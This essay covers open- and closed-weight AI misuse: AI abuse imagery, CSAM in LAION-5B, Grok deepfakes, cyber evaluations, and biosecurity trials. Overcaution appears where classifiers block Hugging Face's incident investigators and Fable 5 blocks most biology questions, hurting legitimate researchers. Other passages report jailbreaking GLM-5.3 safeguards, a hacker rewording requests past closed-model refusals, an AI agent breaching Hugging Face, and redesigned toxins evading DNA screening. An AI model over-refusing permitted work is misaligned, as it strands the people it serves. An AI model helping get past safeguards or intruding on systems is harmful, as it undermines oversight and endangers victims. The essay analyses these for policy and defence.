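The 2024 total is an estimate calculated from the 14% rise in 2025 reported in the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The image-only figures come from Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

The trend in 2025 depends heavily on the measure. Reports containing realistic AI abuse material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The number of images and videos rose by only 14%. The two figures can differ this much because one report can contain a single picture or hundreds. Still images seem to have fallen by about a third in 2025 while videos multiplied, but images then rose sharply in 2026. The problem is clearly getting worse,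 especially for video, but the counts don't support a precise growth rate.

They also don't measure how much of this material exists. The IWF cannot see what offenders keep on their own devices or share through encrypted networks. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) reports that IWF analysts label an image as AI-generated if, for example, it contains obvious mistakes or the victim says it is fake. They probably miss many of the most convincing fakes. A file sometimes contains the name of the model that made it, but offenders can remove the name, so nobody can say what share of the 8,029 items came from Stable Diffusion, or even from open models as a group. AI material is still a small part of the abuse material the IWF handles.

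Children's own reports provide some separate evidence. In the first half of 2026, British children reported 420 cases of sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. According to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, some of these may have been made with ordinary editing software.

### What outsiders found in the training data

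Openness also helped outsiders find abuse material in the data behind Stable Diffusion. Its developers had trained it on parts of LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, with their captions. LAION, the non-profit that compiled the list, did not store the pictures.

Fortune (2023) reports that the search began in September 2023 with a tip from a researcher who had noticed suspicious words in the captions of a public dataset. David Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, then worked out how to look for illegal pictures without viewing them. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

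- **Fingerprints of known images.** PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, turns a picture into a code and compares it with the codes of known abuse images. It can recognise a picture even after small changes. A second kind of fingerprint finds only exact copies.
- **Similar images.** Software searched the dataset for the closest neighbours of pictures that had already matched, since these might be abuse images that no database yet contained.
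- **Classifiers.** Other programs estimated whether a picture was likely to show abuse.

Thiel's team reported the links to child-protection organisations, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could.

The team examined more than 32 million entries, about 0.5% of the dataset. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that the team found 3,226 suspected items and that outside experts validated 1,008 of them. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the researchers thought the confirmed number was "a significant undercount".

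The effect of these pictures on Stable Diffusion is less certain. Stability AI told Bloomberg that it had filtered the data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Thiel noted that a model that has learned about children and sexual activity can combine the two without having seen any abuse. He still thought the images probably had some influence, and that repeated copies would reinforce the likenesses of particular victims.

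Thiel's discovery is one of the better examples of outsiders finding a problem because a developer had made something public. OpenAI never published DALL-E 2's training data, so nobody outside the company could have run the same search on it. But the discovery depended on open data, not open weights. A company can publish either one without the other, so Thiel could have found the problem even if Stability AI had kept Stable Diffusion's weights secret.

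Broad access was also not strictly necessary. LAION could have asked child-protection organisations to check the list before publishing it, and its leaders had discussed the possibility of abuse material in their datasets as early as 2021. Thiel thought a dataset like this should have been "confined to a research operation", or at least handled with far more care before anyone made it public (Fortune (2023)). An outsider noticed the problem by reading public captions, but confirming the matches took a small number of authorised specialists, because most American institutions cannot legally view abuse images, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

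### Cleaning the data and failing to recall the model

LAION took its datasets offline in December 2023. On 30 August 2024, after working with Stanford, the IWF and the Canadian centre, it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024). It removed 2,236 links, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. Anyone training a new model could now use the cleaned list, but saved copies of the old one remained.

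The existing models were harder to deal with. The Stanford report recommended that people stop distributing generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. Thiel was most concerned about Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early, lightly filtered version that he called the most popular model for explicit images. Stability AI had filtered later versions more heavily, but many users disliked them and kept using the old one.

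Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, in late August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the model had been easily accessible there until then. The removal stopped new downloads from that page, but people who had already saved the model could still use it and upload it elsewhere. In November, a Partnership on AI (2024) case study of the child-safety group Thorn still described models based on version 1.5 as the most popular way to generate abuse images in dark-web communities.

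Since nobody can delete every copy of an openly released model, Britain has tried to deter the people who adapt and share the copies. It is now illegal there to adapt or distribute AI models designed to produce abuse material, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The law may make such models harder to find, but it depends on police identifying people who take care to stay anonymous.

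### What artists and researchers gained

Unlike a hosted service, Stable Diffusion also let people make pictures without paying for each one and build the model into their own software. In 2023 Lvmin Zhang and colleagues at Stanford published ControlNet, an addition to Stable Diffusion that lets an artist guide a picture with a sketch or a human pose. They needed the model's weights to build it. Medical researchers fine-tuned the model to produce artificial chest X-rays, which can help train diagnostic software when real scans are scarce.

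The public data was just as useful to researchers. Using 400 million image-caption pairs from LAION, they trained models that matched or nearly matched OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data was secret. Knowing Machines used LAION-5B to show how such datasets are made. The dataset included a picture only if CLIP rated it a close enough match for its caption, so one AI model's ratings largely determined what later models would learn from.

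The open release of Stable Diffusion's weights mainly benefited people who wanted to study or change the model. Most people who only wanted to turn a sentence into a picture gained less, because DALL-E 2 became available to everyone about five weeks later. But the freedom to fine-tune a model on a few pictures also makes it very useful to someone who wants to create abuse images of a particular child.

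### Grok: the same harm from a closed service

Open weights do not appear to be the main cause of this harm, since Elon Musk's company xAI kept its model on its own computers and still did not avoid it. In late December 2025, xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok on the social network X. Users could alter photographs of real people with requests such as "remove her clothes", according to an AFP report carried by LexisNexis.

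Grok then posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, according to The New York Times (2026), which conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of them (41%) were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period. It classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, which implies about 3 million out of 4.6 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The second estimate is higher partly because it includes images of men and children.

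The Center also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. This estimate is based on roughly 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by about 20% either way. Red Hot Cyber reports that the Center used an AI model to sort the images, but people checked all those of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the estimate does not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures that Grok invented. "Sexualised" is also a broader category than the illegal material the IWF counts, so comparing the 23,000 with the IWF's 8,029 does not show that Grok produced more abuse material than all other tools combined.

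The three systems differed in more than who held the weights.

| | DALL-E 2 in 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Grok on X at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the model | OpenAI | Anyone with a copy | xAI |
| Safeguards | Filters and monitoring | A filter that users could switch off | Too weak to stop users undressing real people |
| Who could easily use it | People from a waiting list, then the public | People with a suitable computer, or users of services built on the model | Users of a large social network |
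| What the developer could change later | The service for every user | Only new versions | The service for every user |

Grok was used to make sexual deepfakes on a huge scale even though it was closed, so open weights are not necessary for this harm. DALL-E 2 was also closed, so the difference between the two must have another cause, probably Grok's weak safeguards and its place inside a social network, where a user could find a woman's photograph, alter it and publish the result without leaving the site. Millions of people who would never have installed Stable Diffusion could do this in seconds.

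Open models still matter for the most committed offenders. The IWF found dark-web users advising each other against Grok's image generator and other hosted tools, because a company might keep records and identify them. Some forums banned members who used such tools for abuse material. Even a badly guarded closed service deterred some of these people, though how many is unknown, while an open model offered them privacy and a way to imitate particular victims. Grok's images were easy to count because it posted them in public, whereas much of what people make with open models never leaves their own computers, so comparing the known totals would make open weights look safer than they are.

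The two kinds of release also differed in whether the company could restrict the model afterwards. On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image editing to paying users, and five days later X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people in images. It took just over two weeks from the launch to impose a restriction, and Stability AI could never have imposed one on the copies of Stable Diffusion. By then the pictures had spread, and in June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that had found explicit fakes still on the platform.

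Governments could hold X responsible for what Grok produced. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States started investigations, and several countries banned Grok. The British regulator, Ofcom, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X said publicly that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, which blamed users for content its own service had produced at their request. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it.

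## Open-weight language models: predicted and recorded harm

Language models also became available for anyone to download and keep, but the first major case was unintended. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models, and offered their weights only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. Kapoor and colleagues cite LLaMA as evidence that limits on who can use a model's weights are hard to enforce. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops, and a Stanford team had turned it into a chatbot for less than $600.

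### From LLaMA to the Chinese open models

Meta itself published the next version, Llama 2, in July 2023, under a licence that let most companies use it for free but prohibited military use. The licence was difficult to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were later used for Chinese military purposes.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI followed in August with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. By mid-2026 the strongest open models were Chinese. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July.

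In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between the release of each open model's weights and the earlier release of the first public closed model to reach the same score on a general index of ability.

| Open-weight model | Year | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2026 | 64 |
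| Amazon Ergo | 2026 | 175 |

These figures show no clear trend. The gap was already short in 2024, and it varies more between developers than between years. The true gap may be longer, because companies often have better models they have not released.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what a skilled attacker might do with the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Other open models did about as well. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not advance them substantially, and released it. Like other assessments of marginal risk, the test covered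 only dangers the company had already thought of.

### The predictions of 2023

After the LLaMA leak, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to warn of spam, fraud, malware, and harassment. Researchers also warned of disinformation, sexual images made without consent, and biological weapons.

A 2023 experiment with Llama 2 illustrates how hard these warnings were to assess. Anjali Gopal, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues asked volunteers to use the model to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary model usually refused to help, but a version trained not to refuse gave some volunteers nearly all the key information. This was good evidence that safeguards can be removed once a model's weights are published. But the experiment had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not show how much the model had added.

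Kapoor and colleagues found the same gap in most of the studies they reviewed in early 2024. They thought the marginal risk was low for finding software flaws, because automatic tools for this had existed for years and defenders had used them too. They expected such judgements to change as models and defences improved.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reached a similar position in a July 2024 report. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act if the risks grew. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the executive order that had called for the report.

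Since then, government institutes in Britain and the United States have begun testing leading open models, often within weeks of their launch, so there is much better evidence about what the models can do. But acting on that evidence has become harder. Zhang notes that governments have no clear procedure for deciding when to restrict a release, and an American restriction on publishing weights would not bind the Chinese companies that now publish the strongest open models.

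### The record so far

| Harm predicted in 2023 | Public record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Disinformation | A Russian network wrote fake news with altered open models |
| Scams and spam | Common, but nobody knows what share open models wrote |
| Sexual images made without consent | Widespread, through image generators |
| Cyberattacks | Open models succeed in tests; one of the best-documented criminal cases involved closed models |
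| Biological weapons | No publicly known attack |

In 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian disinformation network of fake news sites, was running uncensored versions of Llama 3 on its own machines, where no AI company could monitor or block their use.

The hacking case is more surprising. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a modestly skilled hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models that he had permission for the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten rule violations, and after each one he reworded his request and carried on. Investigators learned this from his working files.

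Such luck is rare, so the record of misuse is certainly incomplete, especially for open models that criminals run on their own computers.

People made new predictions of harm in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with exceptional hacking ability. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits his reply to such warnings. In early October he had written that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had reached about Mythos's level, and that little seemed to have changed more than a month after Z.ai released its weights. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open from the start.

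Within weeks, a wave of critical software flaws became public and strained the people who respond to attacks. Lambert still largely defends his view, but he is "nervous about it" and doubts that "fine" is the right word. These disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because defenders disclose flaws to fix them, and they need not say which model found the flaw. But the disclosures suggest that a month without visible harm was too short to settle the question.

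### How far behind open models are at hacking

The most detailed measurement is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. It found that recent open models performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

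AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes.

| Level of task | Experience it typically requires | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little knowledge of security | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

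Each model had five attempts at every task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, matched a closed model released five months before it.

The second kind of test measured whether a model could carry out a whole attack without help. AISI's experts built simulated company networks with deliberate weaknesses. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best even when it was released.

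The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones because they have no human defenders or security software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the 70 tasks, because it had only a few networks. The scores don't show whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. But AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

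Price matters as well as ability. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, while the closed model it matched cost $12.50. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek.

### Kimi K3 and the models after it

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 recent flaws in V8, a part of the Chrome browser. The models were given each flaw and had to turn it into a working attack. The most serious result is code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, while the leading closed models achieved it for 20 on average.

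With no successes in 41 attempts, the true success rate could still be up to about 7%, far below the leaders' 49%. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind on Raschka's general index, so a model can be close to the leaders overall but far behind in a particular skill. Closed models had also improved unusually sharply at hacking that April, and a model even a few months behind would not yet have made that improvement.

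Kimi K3 did better on the simulated network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leaders. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten. For an attacker who can keep trying, Kimi K3's one success matters more than its average. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. In a well-defended network, though, early failures might alert someone before an attempt succeeds.

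By October, GLM-5.3 had overtaken Kimi K3 as the leading open model for hacking, according to the research group Epoch AI, whose estimate combines several tests into one score (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | April 2026 | 165 |
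| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Autumn 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 therefore performed about as well as the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, and Epoch's method differs from AISI's, so the slightly longer lag doesn't mean the gap had widened since July. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model.

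In December, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model from June, at hacking. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the open model completed an attack on a small simulated network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, the open model succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Chance could easily explain such small differences, so it is safer to call the two models equal than to call the open one better. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

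AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap between open and closed models has stayed broadly the same as open models have become more capable. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models had already completed.

### Why Hugging Face investigated with an open model

In July 2026, the model-sharing website Hugging Face discovered that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what the intruder had done.

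Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried to analyze records of the attack with leading closed models, through commercial services. The services blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also meant that the records, which mentioned stolen passwords and other credentials, did not have to leave the company.

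Hugging Face did not know at first which model had powered the intruder. OpenAI soon said that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not yet released, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Keeping the stronger model from the public had not prevented the harm. Closed models caused the damage and an open one helped to investigate it, whereas people who argue about open weights usually picture a criminal with a downloaded model and a defender with a better, closed one.

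The case is strong evidence that open models can help defenders, but it doesn't show that every model should be open. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. An AI company could lift its filters for security teams it has checked in advance, which would have solved the first problem but not the second. GLM-5.2 was good enough even though it was several months behind the best closed models. If that is typical, defenders would keep much of this benefit even if developers waited some months before publishing the weights of their strongest models.

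Attackers can download the same weights as everyone else. The safety group SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3, delaying the release of its weights for safety reasons. A researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly done this before. Z.ai also added screening, monitoring and training to refuse malicious requests, but only the training comes with the downloaded weights.

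The training was easy to circumvent. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report getting past the model's safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI had similar results with other open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, refused none of AISI's hacking tasks.

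Attackers could use an open-weight model to harm ordinary users of the Firefox browser. Its makers publish repairs to the code before the finished update reaches people's computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's makers can shorten the delay, but they can't stop anyone from using the model this way.

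### Whether a head start is still worth having

Uren thinks that open models have made the argument over restriction pointless. He calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has something like Mythos on a home computer. The filters on two closed models barely slowed down the hacker in Addis Ababa, which supports Uren's view. Restriction also hinders most defenders, who have to manage without a closed model or use it through filters like those that blocked Hugging Face.

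I would not conclude from this that early restriction achieves nothing.

Open models catch up, which is a reason to limit how long a restriction lasts and to use the time well. They took roughly five to seven months to approach the level of Mythos Preview, close to the 168-day head start that came out best in Landolt and colleagues' main calculation. In that time, Fasano and colleagues say, chosen defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. That number overstates the protection gained, because flaws still have to be fixed after they are found. But if the model had been open, attackers could have searched for the same flaws from the first day.

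The lag may also depend partly on the restrictions on closed models. A developer can train a model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot AI of doing this with an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at hacking, if the answers it learned from were mostly about other subjects. If so, limiting access to a closed model's hacking abilities also delays their spread to open models. Nobody has established this, and Kimi K3.1 Pro closed much of the gap within months anyway.

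Each restriction therefore delays open access to a model's capabilities by a few months, and developers can repeat it with each new model. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects today's best closed models to have open equivalents in 2027. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how quickly people can build a defence. Half a year is long enough to repair many software flaws but rarely long enough to produce a new vaccine, so the same delay would offer much less protection against a model that helped someone make a dangerous virus.

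## AI tools for biology: withheld data and vetted access

Two kinds of AI tool can help with biology. General chat models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, explain methods, find papers and suggest why an experiment failed, so they might let more people do what experts already can. Biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They do not teach a beginner how to work in a laboratory, but they can predict the effect of a mutation or design a protein that does not exist in nature, which might let experts do something new. Developers have restricted access to the two kinds in different ways.

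### Evo 2: open weights, with some viruses left out

In February 2025, the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, and its partners published Evo 2, a model trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. Evo 2 predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as GPT-2 predicted the next word in a text. If it assigns a much lower probability to a mutated gene than to the normal one, the mutation is probably harmful. In a test on mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, it distinguished harmful mutations from harmless ones more than 90% of the time.

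Anyone can download Evo 2's weights, so the Arc Institute could not rely on filters or monitoring to prevent misuse. Instead, it trained the model without the genomes of any viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi. This should make every downloaded copy bad at working with such viruses, but it also makes the model less useful to people who develop vaccines and antiviral drugs.

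*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested this precaution in the smaller of Evo 2's two main versions. The tests measured how well the model handled viruses left out of its training data, whether it could predict the effects of mutations and the severity of the disease a virus causes, and how much the results changed with further training. Leaving out the data was a limited safeguard on its own, because a determined user could restore some of the missing ability. The result does not show that Evo 2 is dangerous, since predicting a property of a virus is a long way from making one. But the Arc Institute cannot add a stronger safeguard to copies that people already have.

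Other developers withhold their biological models and publish only partial descriptions of them. This approach may also become less effective. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), AISI describes a new test of whether AI agents can recreate such a model from limited public information. If they can, withholding a model will delay others' access to its capabilities for less time.

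### Redesigned toxins and the companies that make DNA

Most biologists order DNA from specialised companies, many of which screen each order for sequences from dangerous organisms or toxins. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing for a workshop on AI safety. They wondered whether AI protein-design tools could redesign a toxin so that the screening software would miss it. The tools they used were open-source, so others could have used them to test the same idea.

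Their first test used ricin, a well-known poison. According to The Tech (2025), they submitted redesigned sequences to four DNA companies, and virtually all the sequences passed. The full study covered more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern. eWeek's *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that, for some toxins, up to 100% of the variants escaped detection before the fix. The researchers worked only on computers and never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous.

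Horvitz and Wittmann privately warned the suppliers about the gap, as security researchers do with software flaws, and worked with them on a fix, which then went to DNA companies around the world. On average, the updated software caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to still work. The project stayed confidential for two years, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. *Science* published the results on 2 October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

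The paper describes the problem in general terms and leaves out data and code that could help an attacker. Microsoft gave that material to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, along with an endowment to pay for managing it. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard and checks who is requesting each part and why. In the H5N1 dispute of 2012, the American advisory board wanted a similar arrangement but had to give up the idea because nobody could run it. The arrangement for the *Science* paper shows that a journal can publish a finding while an outside body controls access to the most sensitive details, at least when a wealthy company pays.

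The study is among the best examples of a defensive window in biology, and it gives some support to both sides of the argument over access. People outside the screening companies used openly available tools to find the problem, as supporters of broad access would expect, but they fixed it in secret. The secrecy worked partly by luck, since another group with the same tools could have found the problem at any time during those two years.

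### The safeguards of 2025

Chat models raised a different fear, that they would help people with little training to make a biological weapon. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule this out. In a small trial, people using Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it, compared with 1.70 times for the weaker Sonnet 4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

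Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also searched past conversations for misuse and paid outsiders to report weaknesses. It exempted some users from the classifiers after checking their organisations by hand. OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as highly capable in biology.

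Both companies acted before anyone had shown that a chat model could help a beginner succeed in a real laboratory. The largest test of whether it could was under way the same summer.

### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial for which Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use chat models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ran without their safety classifiers.

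Over eight weeks, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks without a teacher. The tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

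Biologists and experienced forecasters had expected a different result, predicting 27% with AI and 12% without. Participants who used AI lost faith in the models over the weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source.

The models may still have helped. People with AI got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In growing human cells, 69% of them succeeded, against 55% of the others, a difference that could just about be due to chance. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. So few people finished the central tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but it could easily have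 missed a moderate one.

Trials of computer-based tasks have had quite different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with chat models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with chat models also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than novices using them.

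| Trial | Participants | Type of work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-planning exercise, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of a benefit |
| Pilot study, 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory | Leaned towards a benefit, but too small to tell |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people | Laboratory | No significant difference in completing the central tasks |
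| Zhang | 57 people | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate |

The difference may be partly due to bad advice from the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that the models had often given such advice. The more obvious explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. If that were the whole explanation, better chat models would not help much.

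One task began with choosing which pieces of DNA to join, which takes no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, and 12 of them (21%) completed the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, which raises the success rate to 41%. That rate may be too optimistic for beginners in general, because people who choose well may also be better with their hands. Still, it suggests that manual skill was less of a barrier than the headline result implied. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

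*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on attackers' lack of experience. Machines may also take over some of the manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its supplies and deal with breakdowns, and its developers did not test whether a novice could use it for dangerous work.

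The best laboratory evidence is therefore reassuring about the models of mid-2025 but is of little use for judging those of late 2026. Newer trials are small so far. Reflection, an AI company, compared its Beam model with the open-weight Kimi K3 in a planning exercise and found that Beam gave novices less help, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that laboratory trials are still under way.

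### What the safeguards cost researchers

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic thought Fable 5 could give malicious users abilities they could not find anywhere else. It expected the classifiers to block many questions wrongly, but its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that building more precise ones first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes an immediate backlash from researchers.

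By 7 August, Anthropic had improved the classifiers enough to cut these diversions by about 85%. Doctors, students and people with questions about their own health benefited most. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so Fable 5 was still little use for drug development. Because Fable 5 is a hosted model, the improvement reached every user at once, but scientists had to wait for Anthropic to make the change.

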